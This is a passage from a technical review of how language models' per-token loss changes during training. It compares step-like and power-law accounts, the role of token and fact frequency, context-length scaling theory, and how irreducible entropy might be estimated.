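The gradient sets how fast β grows, so β grows as the cube root of training time and the loss falls as time^(−1/3). Halving the loss takes eight times as much training. In the trained network, β grew with an exponent of 0.38, close to the predicted 0.33. The theory does not require a power law in the data. Liu and colleagues report that the loss of the Pythia models also follows the one-third law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to other uses of softmax in a network, each of which can add a similar slow term.

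Even in this theory, the power law comes from averaging over inputs. When the target is nearly certain, the loss on an input falls roughly as e^(−δβ), where δ reflects how far the best answer is ahead of the next best. The loss therefore falls earlier on inputs where the best answer is further ahead. So tokens can be learned at widely different times even if none of them improves in a step.

### Why the same curve can fit both pictures

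An S-curve with a free width can also fit a gradual decline. Suppose the loss on a token follows an exact power law, 3·(a/10)^(−0.2) nats, with a in thousands of steps. The S-curve 1.86 + 2.64·[1 − σ(0.04·a)] is very close to it:

| Training steps | Power law | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 20,000 | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| 40,000 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| 70,000 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.89 | 1.91 |

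With checkpoints every 10,000 steps, the S-curve accounts for about 98% of the variation and is never off by more than 0.1 nats. On real tokens, noise could easily hide a difference that small.

The width of the fitted curve would still show that the drop was gradual, because this curve would take 110,000 training steps to go from 10% to 90% of its drop, which is longer than the whole run. The distribution of widths, as a fraction of the run, is therefore better evidence of whether tokens are learned in steps than the quality of the fit.

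Conversely, a steep power law with a floor can fit the loss on a token well if that loss drops early and then stays flat. But a power law always falls fastest at the start, so it cannot describe a loss that stays flat for half the run and then drops. The step and power-law accounts therefore differ mainly on tokens learned late.

Wang and colleagues do show tokens like that. They divided the training run into ten intervals and plotted five tokens whose learning times fell in each interval. But they chose tokens with a high signal, so these 50 curves show that late drops exist in ordinary text, but not that most tokens have them. An S-curve also doesn't suit a prediction that gets worse and then recovers, as happened on the two-name sentences in *Copying Before Suppression*.

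The apparent shape of a loss curve also depends on the choice of axis. A loss that decays exponentially falls fastest at the start when plotted against training steps, but looks like an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of steps. Xia and colleagues found that improvement on a task can also look sudden across model sizes but gradual within a training run. The Pythia curves compare seven finished models, while the main run by Wang and colleagues follows a single model through its checkpoints, so the two studies could find different shapes and both be correct.

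### What would settle it

The most direct test is to fit several formulas to half of each token's checkpoints and compare how well they predict its loss at the rest. The formulas should include an S-curve, a power law with a floor, an exponential, and a flexible smooth curve like the one Chang and colleagues used. A formula that only fits the noise will predict the unseen checkpoints poorly. Researchers would need to sample tokens at random instead of choosing the clearest ones, and report results separately for tokens whose loss falls late.

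Wang and colleagues should also run their analysis on simulated data. If they generated tokens whose losses fall gradually at different times, added realistic noise, and still found narrow S-curves and a close match to the average, that would show the method cannot distinguish sudden drops from gradual ones. They have released a million token curves from their main run, so other researchers could do both tests without training a new model.

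New training runs could answer the remaining questions. Saving more checkpoints around the time a token is learned would show whether its drop in loss has intermediate stages. Repeating each run with several random seeds, and keeping a separate curve for each seed, would show what share of all drops recur across seeds. Doing the same for curves over data or model size would take a lot of compute, because each point on those curves is a separate training run.

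### Learning that the loss does not show

A token's loss can drop in a step even when the model learned gradually. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with exact answers, including binary addition and finding the shortest path between two points in a network. On six of them, as compute increased, the best loss for a given amount of compute barely improved over a long range and then fell quickly.

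They tested whether the models were learning anything while the loss was flat. A useful intermediate result in binary addition is the carry bit, the 1 passed on to the next column. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the carry bit from the network's internal activity. For some positions in the sum, the probe succeeded before the loss fell. They call such intermediate results *quiet features*, and also found them in multiplication and two other tasks.

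To see whether the models used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction the probe had found. The loss on 16-bit addition rose from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.031 nats, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. But removing the direction for a digit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication, though it greatly raised the loss on 32-bit addition, to 0.79 nats.

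The addition test used models that had already solved the task, since their loss was close to zero. It shows that such models depend on the carry bit, but not that the early, quiet version of the feature had the same function. Many quiet features also became harder for the probes to read after the loss fell, which may mean that the models switched to another method.

Naidu and colleagues think the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so a model that has learned only some of the parts still gets the answer wrong. This fits well with the results on finding the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum, where the loss had separate slow and fast periods for longer lists but not for lists of 8 numbers.

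Conversely, a loss that looks smooth can contain sudden changes. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits up the loss on each token by direction. For each chosen direction, its method, POLCA, multiplies the slope of the token's loss in that direction by the distance the parameters moved, and adds a correction for curvature. Adding up these values over training gives a curve for each token and direction, and tokens with similar curves are then grouped. A polygenic token can belong to a different group in each direction, which the gradient clustering on Pythia did not allow.

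The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens and units, but it did not isolate the tokens that involve a carry, which made up 51% of the best group. With POLCA, they made up 97%. So the model had learned something about carrying that did not show clearly in the loss of individual tokens.

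Kangaslahti and colleagues also found that 35.5% of the POLCA groups, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss, had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. However, they define a breakthrough as the point where a curve changes pace the most, with no minimum size, so every curve has one, even if it bends only slightly. The result therefore shows that many of the changes came late, but not that they were sudden.

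In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups mostly matched points of grammar. One contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Several of the groups' curves changed abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, as one would expect for polygenic tokens under the quantization model. But the result depends on how the researchers split the loss. They chose the directions in which the loss had the highest curvature, and dropped any direction or token whose share of the loss rose overall. With random directions in the addition task, the share of groups with a late breakthrough fell from 35.5% to 3.1%.

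## Does frequency in the training data predict what improves?

Frequency is the best simple predictor of when a language model learns a token, but a much weaker predictor of whether the loss on that token will later rise. Studies of frequency also count different things. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper's middle name was Rose". A researcher could count how often the training data contain:

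- the token "Rose", which is common
- a short phrase, or n-gram, such as "middle name was Rose", which is rare
- the fact about this keeper, in any wording, which may appear once or not at all
- the skill of recognising that "middle name was" calls for a given name, which many sentences require

The loss on a common token can stay high when predicting it depends on a rare fact. Anyone with the training data can count tokens and n-grams exactly. Facts are harder to count because their wording varies, and nobody has a reliable way to count skills in ordinary text. The quantization model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law.

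### Predicting a token's loss curve

Chang and colleagues tested how well simple features of a text predict the loss curves of single tokens. They trained a small model in five separate runs, each making about six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of English, and used the curves of a million token instances. Each token's curve was very similar across runs, which gave them a stable target to predict.

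The researchers reduced each curve to five numbers and tried to predict each number from six features. The two main features were the token's frequency and its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the previous four tokens in the training data). They added the features to a linear regression one at a time, starting with token frequency. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each step accounts for.

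| Measure | How it is calculated | Token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | All six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Mean over the last quarter of training | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.612 |
| Variability within a run | Standard deviation over the last quarter | 0.248 | 0.050 | 0.315 |
| Age of acquisition | Step (on a log scale) where the smoothed curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.781 |
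| Forgetting | Sum of all rises in the smoothed curve | 0.083 | 0.149 | 0.272 |
| Variability between runs | Average squared distance between the smoothed curves | 0.195 | 0.042 | 0.281 |

Frequent tokens reached a lower loss and reached it sooner, and their loss varied less and rose fewer times. The other four features were context length, how common the context's words were, how varied the token's usual contexts were, and the token's part of speech. None of these four added more than 0.028 to any row.

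The 0.763 for age of acquisition is high partly because of how age of acquisition is defined. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is a loss of 15.6 bits. If a token makes up one in 20 of all tokens and its loss eventually falls to 1 bit, the halfway point between chance and its final loss is 8.3 bits. A model that has learned only token frequencies has a loss of 4.3 bits on that token, so it passes the halfway point before it learns to use context. On a token that makes up one in a million, the same model has a loss of 19.9 bits, which is worse than chance. Much of the link between frequency and age of acquisition may therefore come from models learning token frequencies first, which they do within about the first thousand steps.

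Age of acquisition can also look early for tokens that the model never learns. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that had some of the lowest 5-gram probabilities and some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 96% of them, the loss never got more than 5% better than chance. When a token's loss barely drops from its starting value, the loss curve gets halfway to its lowest point almost at once.

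5-gram probability predicts forgetting better than token frequency does, even though token frequency comes first in the regression and is therefore assigned the overlap between the two. One likely reason is that many of these rises in loss are improvements. A model that gets better at judging how a phrase continues should give less probability to an unlikely continuation, as the large model did with token B. Chang and colleagues also note that "forgetting" in their sense doesn't always mean a worse model.

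The six features leave most of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Forgetting scores for the same tokens had a correlation of 0.79 between runs, so this variation isn't mainly noise. Something else about the tokens and their contexts makes the loss rise across runs.

Some of these rises reverse. Among the million tokens, 269 were in both the top 5% for forgetting and the bottom 5% for final loss. On 92% of them, the loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Loss on a single token can therefore get worse and then better, which Xia and colleagues could not establish from their averages over groups of OPT tokens. But these 269 tokens were selected for being extreme, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

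Michaelov and colleagues report that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words together account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to different words. That figure is the highest from more than 1,400 checkpoints, and it describes differences between words at one checkpoint, not how much the prediction of each word improves. The test sentences also had no capitalised words after the first word, which excludes nearly all names, where knowledge of particular facts should matter most.

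### Do larger models gain more on rare words or common ones?

Chang and colleagues used only one model size. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, compared sizes within the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families to find out why larger models are worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. They took four collections of stories and articles with recorded reading times and split the words, counting every occurrence, into five equal groups by frequency.

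The loss gap between small and large models was largest on the rarest fifth of words. Larger models predicted these words so well that their losses no longer matched how difficult the words were for human readers.

In the first 256 training steps, Pythia models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent tokens. Size made little difference up to step 1,000. From step 2,000, after about 4 billion training tokens, the larger models pulled ahead. By the end of training, the gap between larger and smaller models was wider for each rarer group of tokens.

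Chung and Kim (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. In their main experiment, they enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and kept the training text the same. To compare vocabularies fairly, they added up the losses on the pieces of each split word. Loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell from 4.07 to 3.98 nats, while loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4, which cuts their probability to about a ninth. The mean loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, because the 2,500 frequent words make up about three quarters of the text.

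Chung and Kim then compared models of different sizes with a fixed vocabulary, and again most of the gain was on frequent words:

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Loss on frequent words | Loss on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion and 7 billion | 3.01 → 2.55 | 4.99 → 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion and 7 billion | 2.60 → 2.20 | 4.27 → 4.19 |

Frequent words could provide most of the total gain even if loss fell more on each rare word, because they make up more of the text. For example, if loss falls by 0.2 nats on words that make up 75% of a text, the mean falls by 0.15. If it falls by a full nat on words that make up 2%, the mean falls by only 0.02. This could explain only part of the difference between the two studies, because the losses in the table are per word, and they also fell more for frequent words.

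The studies also define "rare" very differently. The rarest group in Oh and colleagues makes up a fifth of the words in running text, so it includes nearly every word outside the few thousand most common. In the table, Chung and Kim's rare words are the last 10,000 entries on a list of 333,333, and each occurs about once in every 100 million words.

Chung and Kim also define "frequent" differently from Oh and colleagues. Their average loss on frequent words is higher than the mean loss on the whole text, even though these words make up most of it. This suggests that the average counts each of the 2,500 words equally, however often it appears. If so, four fifths of the average comes from the 2,000 moderately common words below the top 500, which cover only about 17% of the text, compared with about 58% for the top 500. Oh and colleagues would have put most of these 2,000 words in their second-rarest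 group.

Both results make sense if the benefit of model size increases as words get rarer, then shrinks for words so rare that even a large model has hardly seen them. This is a guess, because neither study measured the whole range of frequencies on the same text.

### How much context a prediction needs

Another possible predictor of what improves is how much preceding text a prediction needs. This is hard to separate from frequency because rare words often depend on distant text. When Oh and colleagues let the Pythia models use only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, loss on the rarest words rose for every model, and more for larger ones. The larger models had also learned stronger associations with nearby words, so longer context was only part of their advantage.

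Wang and colleagues found that models learn rarer tokens later, and also tokens that need more context. But in Chang and colleagues' regression, context length added only 0.001 to the R² for age of acquisition. The two results are compatible because Chang and colleagues measured how much context was available, up to 128 tokens, rather than how much was needed to predict the token. For example, predicting the last word of "once upon a time" requires three words of context, no matter how many words come before them.

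*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses context length to predict how fast the average loss falls as training data grows. The theory needs two measurements.

One is how much extra context helps. Let Hₙ be the expected loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens, and H_∞ its loss with unlimited context. The theory assumes that the difference shrinks as a power law:

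Hₙ − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is how quickly the statistical link between tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, the researchers compared how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strongest pattern in these differences also weakens as a power law, n^(−β).

A training set of D tokens gives only an estimate of these correlations, with a sampling error proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise when n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). The longest context that the model can learn to use is therefore

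n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining reducible loss comes from the text beyond it, and is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

so the exponent for data is α_D = γ/(2β). The researchers measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

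| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (benefit of longer context) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| β (weakening of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Growth in usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Reducible loss left with ten times the data | 64% | 72% |

They then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The average loss fell at close to the predicted rate, particularly for models with longer context windows.

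A stricter test used the loss at each context length separately. Predictions with more context reach a lower loss but need more data to reach it, so their curves are far apart before rescaling. According to the theory, the curves should coincide when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β), and they roughly did. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss also approached its floor faster than the average loss fell, which supports the assumption that models quickly learn to use nearby text.

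This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of scaling laws, because most such theories do not predict an exponent from measurements of real text. But the prediction depends partly on the losses of trained models. Nobody can measure Hₙ directly for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. On WikiText, the correlations followed different power laws at short and long distances, and the researchers used the short-distance one. Even with the largest datasets, their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. It is not yet known whether the formula holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

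Longer context also can't be the only source of power laws. In the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used, the next point depends only on the current one, so earlier points don't help predict it. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data.

Frequency can still matter under this theory. A model needs more data to learn a long-range pattern because the pattern is weak and takes many examples to distinguish from chance. Frequency and context length may both matter because they affect how much evidence for a pattern the training data contain. A useful next step would be to include the length of context needed to predict each token as a variable in Chang and colleagues' regression, and see how much of the effect of frequency remains.

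### Facts that appear often or rarely

For facts, researchers usually measure whether the model answers correctly, not the loss on a token. In influential early work, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person or thing, as Smith, Shock and colleagues recount in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that, in Kandpal and colleagues' results, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one family, BLOOM (R² of 0.98).

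Smith and colleagues put frequency and size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service, which one of them co-founded, to check whether the references were real. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of each reference with its relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

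where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of academic works on the topic. In this formula, a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. It gives these scores for the best- and worst-covered topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (about 1,200,000 works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
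|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raises the score on the common topic much more than on the rare one. From 70 to 405 billion, the gains are almost equal because the score on the common topic is nearing its ceiling. Whether larger models improve more on common or rare knowledge can therefore depend on which sizes a study compares.

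Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 recalled more obscure papers at the larger size. The papers it recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. Even with 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. S is only a proxy for frequency, because the researchers did not have the models' training data. A topic with more literature has more distinct papers to recall as well as more mentions of each one.

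Studies that count facts in the actual training data have found that models recall frequent facts better. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether checkpoints of the open model OLMo could recall it, even early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same tendency in a 1-billion-parameter model, but concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and suggests that the point in training when a fact first appears may matter too.

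*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect in a related test. The researchers replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think did on questions about the documents. The drop was no larger for documents whose original names were common in the training data (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). The average frequency of the names in a document is a crude measure of how well a model has learned the facts in it, so this result is weak evidence against an effect of frequency on recall.

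### What happens when researchers change the frequency

These correlations don't show that frequency causes the improvement, because common facts also tend to be simpler, to appear in more varied wording and to have more related facts around them. Retraining the same model with different frequencies would test causation directly, but it is expensive. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives this cost as its reason for making no causal claims.

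In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of frequency using small models and invented facts. They generated biographies of 320,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%.

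Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the data, accuracy was still close to zero after the model had seen each one about 3,000 times. So there is no fixed number of appearances after which a model will know a fact. A larger model could learn from a smaller share of biographies. When the researchers held the share constant and increased the model's size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then climbed quickly to over 60%.

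Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training spends it where it lowers the loss most. Suppose that web text has a loss of C + A·M^(−α) for a model of capacity M. A little extra capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss in proportion to M^(−(α+1)), while the same capacity spent on a fact lowers it in proportion to how often the fact appears. A fact is worth learning only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

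f_threshold ∝ M^(−(α+1))

In an experiment where some biographies were much more common than others, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. Doubling the model's size therefore lowered the frequency threshold by a factor of about 2.2. The quantization model implies the same formula. If a language model with N parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to N, starting with the most frequent, the rarest one it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)).

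Gu and colleagues also varied how often a skill appeared in the training data. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with web text. Models again failed almost completely until either their size or the share of mathematical text passed a threshold. The test questions used newly drawn numbers, so the result extends the evidence from memorised facts to a procedure, though a very simple one.

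Invented biographies are an extreme case, because a model can't work out a fictional person's birthday from anything else it knows. The biographies also have the same format and difficulty, so they all cross the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, where different facts would have different thresholds.

Their method for teaching rare facts also worked on real biographies. They added short summaries to text from Wikipedia, each containing only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. Because a summary takes up few tokens, each fact appeared more often. When the summaries amounted to 10% as much text as the original biographies, the model learned about 4 times as many facts. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many.

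Removing some facts from the training data can also help. If biographies make up a fixed share of the training text, including fewer people means that each one appears more often. In a test with 1.28 million fictional people and a 410-million-parameter model, accuracy was near zero when the training data covered everyone. It rose to 39.8% when the researchers kept a random 56.25% of the biographies, but was almost zero when they kept 62.5%, because each person still appeared too rarely.

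## How much of a token's loss could any model remove?

A model that had learned every fact and skill in its training data would still have some loss, because a text can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. The part of the expected loss that remains for a perfect predictor is the *irreducible entropy*, and the rest is the *reducible loss*. The split is defined exactly, but nobody can measure it directly on ordinary text.

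### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that in a given context the true probability of the next token v is p(v), and the model gives it q(v). If v follows, the loss is −ln q(v), which is the same as −ln p(v) + ln(p(v)/q(v)). Averaging over all the tokens that could follow, weighted by their true probabilities, gives

−Σ p(v)·ln q(v) = −Σ p(v)·ln p(v) + Σ p(v)·ln(p(v)/q(v))

The left side is the expected loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so it is the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same identity for a whole language, with both terms averaged over contexts.

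The entropy of the next token depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use. "She handed him the" has many plausible continuations, but far fewer if the previous page was about a missing key. A model with a short context window therefore has a higher minimum loss than one whose window covers the whole document.

### Why one observed token is not enough

Suppose a text says "Here is a random digit:" and the digit really is random. The table compares three models, with losses in nats.

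| Model | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other digit | Loss if 7 follows | Loss if another digit follows | Expected loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Biased | 0.376 | 0.069 | 0.98 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| Very biased | 0.607 | 0.044 | 0.50 | 3.13 | 2.87 | 0.56 |

The perfect model has a loss of 2.30 nats whatever the digit is, and no model can do better on average. But if the digit in the evaluation text happens to be 7, the worst of the three models gets a loss of only 0.5 nats by luck. A model could also get 0.5 by memorising that document, but this would not help it predict the digit in a new one.

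The identity therefore holds only in expectation over possible next tokens. On one observed token, a model's loss minus a perfect model's loss can be negative, as it is here (0.50 − 2.30 = −1.80). *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about ordinary text. The entropy comes from the choices that human writers could have made, so the model's loss on a word doesn't show how much of that loss is entropy.

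### The fitted floor

The most common estimate of the entropy is the constant E in a scaling law, such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. It is an average for a whole evaluation text, so it can't be divided among tokens. It is also an extrapolation to models far larger than any in the data.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows how much estimates of reducible loss depend on the assumed floor. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte of text so that they could compare models with different tokenizers. Extrapolating from public models gave a floor of 0.593, while the best model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The true floor could be anywhere between these values or below both, so they repeated their calculations with each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, so its reducible loss is 0.044 with the higher floor and about twice that,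 0.089, with the lower one. For Kimi-K2-Base, the reducible loss is zero with the higher floor and 0.045 with the lower one.

A scaling law with a constant term can fit well even if the loss could fall below that constant. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fitted scaling laws to autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input, which here was the internal activity of a language model. The researchers expected a floor of zero because a large enough autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly, but the curve fitted much better with a floor above zero.

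Researchers suspect that some of a language model's internal activity has little structure and is very slow to learn. On pure random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with 0.26 on the activity of a small GPT-2 model. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size removes only 9% of the error, so the error could easily be mistaken for a constant over the range that researchers can test. If language has similarly slow parts, such as very rare facts, the fitted constant E would include some of their reducible loss along with the entropy.

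### Plateaus and repeated contexts

Another possible estimate is the level at which each token's loss settles, such as the end plateau in the S-curves of Wang and colleagues. Even for a perfect model, though, this level is −ln p(v), where v is the token that happened to follow, and not the entropy. In the earlier example, where A follows 99% of the time and B 1%, the entropy is 0.056 nats, but the plateau is 0.010 nats on A and 4.61 on B. Averaging plateaus over a large random sample would solve this problem.

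It would not solve the problem that some plateaus end later. In the arithmetic task that Wang and colleagues used, each answer was certain, so the entropy was zero. But someone who stopped the run before the loss on an answer dropped could have mistaken nearly all of that loss for entropy.

A more direct approach is to take a context that occurs many times in a large collection of text and count which tokens follow it. This works for contexts of one or two tokens. But as Cagnetta and colleagues point out, the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length, so reliable counts for longer contexts would need impossibly large samples. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token contexts.

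Small counts also make text look too predictable. If a context occurs once, only one token has followed it, so the estimated entropy is zero. If "Here is a random digit:" occurs twice, the estimate is zero when the two digits match and 0.69 nats when they differ. The average estimate is 0.62 nats, but the true entropy is 2.30. The long contexts that recur often come mostly from quotations, legal notices and other copied text, which is unusually easy to predict.

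Researchers can avoid small counts by using shorter contexts, but this leaves out information that a good model would use, so the entropy estimate is too high. They can also measure how the estimate falls as contexts get longer and extrapolate. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), earlier work found that such estimates converge extremely slowly. It is still unclear whether their trends would continue in longer texts or come from limited sample sizes.

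### Languages with known entropy

Researchers can calculate the entropy exactly if they invent the language. In the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used, the irreducible entropy at a point with 12 equally likely links is ln 12, or 2.48 nats. Any expected loss above that is reducible.

Predicting those walks requires only one token of context. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial languages in which distant tokens depend on each other. A token at the top of a tree passes its value down through several levels of branches, with random changes on the way, and the tokens at the bottom form the text. In one version, the tokens are colours, and each must differ from its parent.

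With enough branches for each colour, models that see only part of such a text almost always write long sequences that no valid tree could have produced. There is a proof of this for an idealised model, and trained transformers showed the same failure. Transformers that could write intermediate notes matched the true language with far shorter contexts.

Gaitonde and colleagues measured whether the generated texts were valid and how much they varied, not the loss. But divergence adds up over a text, so a small reducible loss per token can matter. Their colour experiment used texts of 4,096 tokens, so a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token would total 4.1 nats per text, and the model would typically give a real text about a sixtieth of its true probability.

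Artificial languages would be useful for testing the other methods, for example by checking whether a fitted E matches the language's known entropy. They can't be used to measure the entropy of English.

### A stronger model as a stand-in for the truth

On ordinary text, researchers can compare a model with a *reference model*, a second model whose loss they use to estimate how low a token's loss can go. If the average loss is 2.50 nats for the model and 2.35 for the reference, at least 0.15 nats of the model's loss is reducible. The reducible part could be larger, because the reference also has some reducible loss. This reasoning fails if the reference has memorised the text. It also fails on single tokens, where the reference may give the correct token a high probability by chance.

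Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, partly avoid the problem of luck by using the reference model's whole distribution instead of its loss on the observed token. A small model may be unsure how to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it does not know the answer, which they call *epistemic* uncertainty. Any model should be unsure how to complete "Vänern is" because the next word is unpredictable, which they call *aleatoric* uncertainty. If the small model is unsure and a much larger one is nearly certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic.

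They then tested whether the small model's internal activity contains this information. They selected tokens where the small model's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits and the large model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They trained a probe to distinguish the two groups using only the small model's activity. To avoid memorised text, the LLaMA tests used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. The researchers also balanced the groups so that the preceding token did not help distinguish them.

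The table shows the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random token from one group above a random token from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. All the probes were linear and trained on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Small model's own entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
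| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A small model's activations contain a good deal of information about whether a larger model would be certain, even on kinds of text the probe has not seen. The task was easier than a real application because the researchers had removed the tokens between the two groups. With these included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

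Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no large model once it is set up. They put one of the small model's guesses into the prompt as if it came from another document, then checked whether the model repeated it. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the guess more readily than one choosing among several valid continuations. The method reached an AUC of up to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, but with Pythia it did no better than the small model's entropy.

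None of these results measures irreducible entropy. The group where both models' predictions are uncertain includes facts that neither model has learned, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. A larger reference model would have learned more of those facts, but it might also have memorised more unpredictable text, which would then look knowable. The researchers tried to create questions with known labels, such as asking for a book's author (one answer) or for a book by an author (many answers), but could not make a varied enough set that the models handled as intended.

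### Rho-1

If some of the loss is irreducible, training on the tokens responsible for it may waste effort. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* and called the resulting models Rho-1.

They continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they recorded the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens into four groups. They later did the same with Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model.

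| Group | Rule | TinyLlama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Fitted loss falls by more than 0.2 | 26% | 28% |
| Rising | Fitted loss rises by more than 0.2 | 12% | 13% |
| Low throughout | Smaller change, with a final loss no higher than the average | 51% | 51% |
| High throughout | Smaller change, with a final loss above the average | 11% | 8% |

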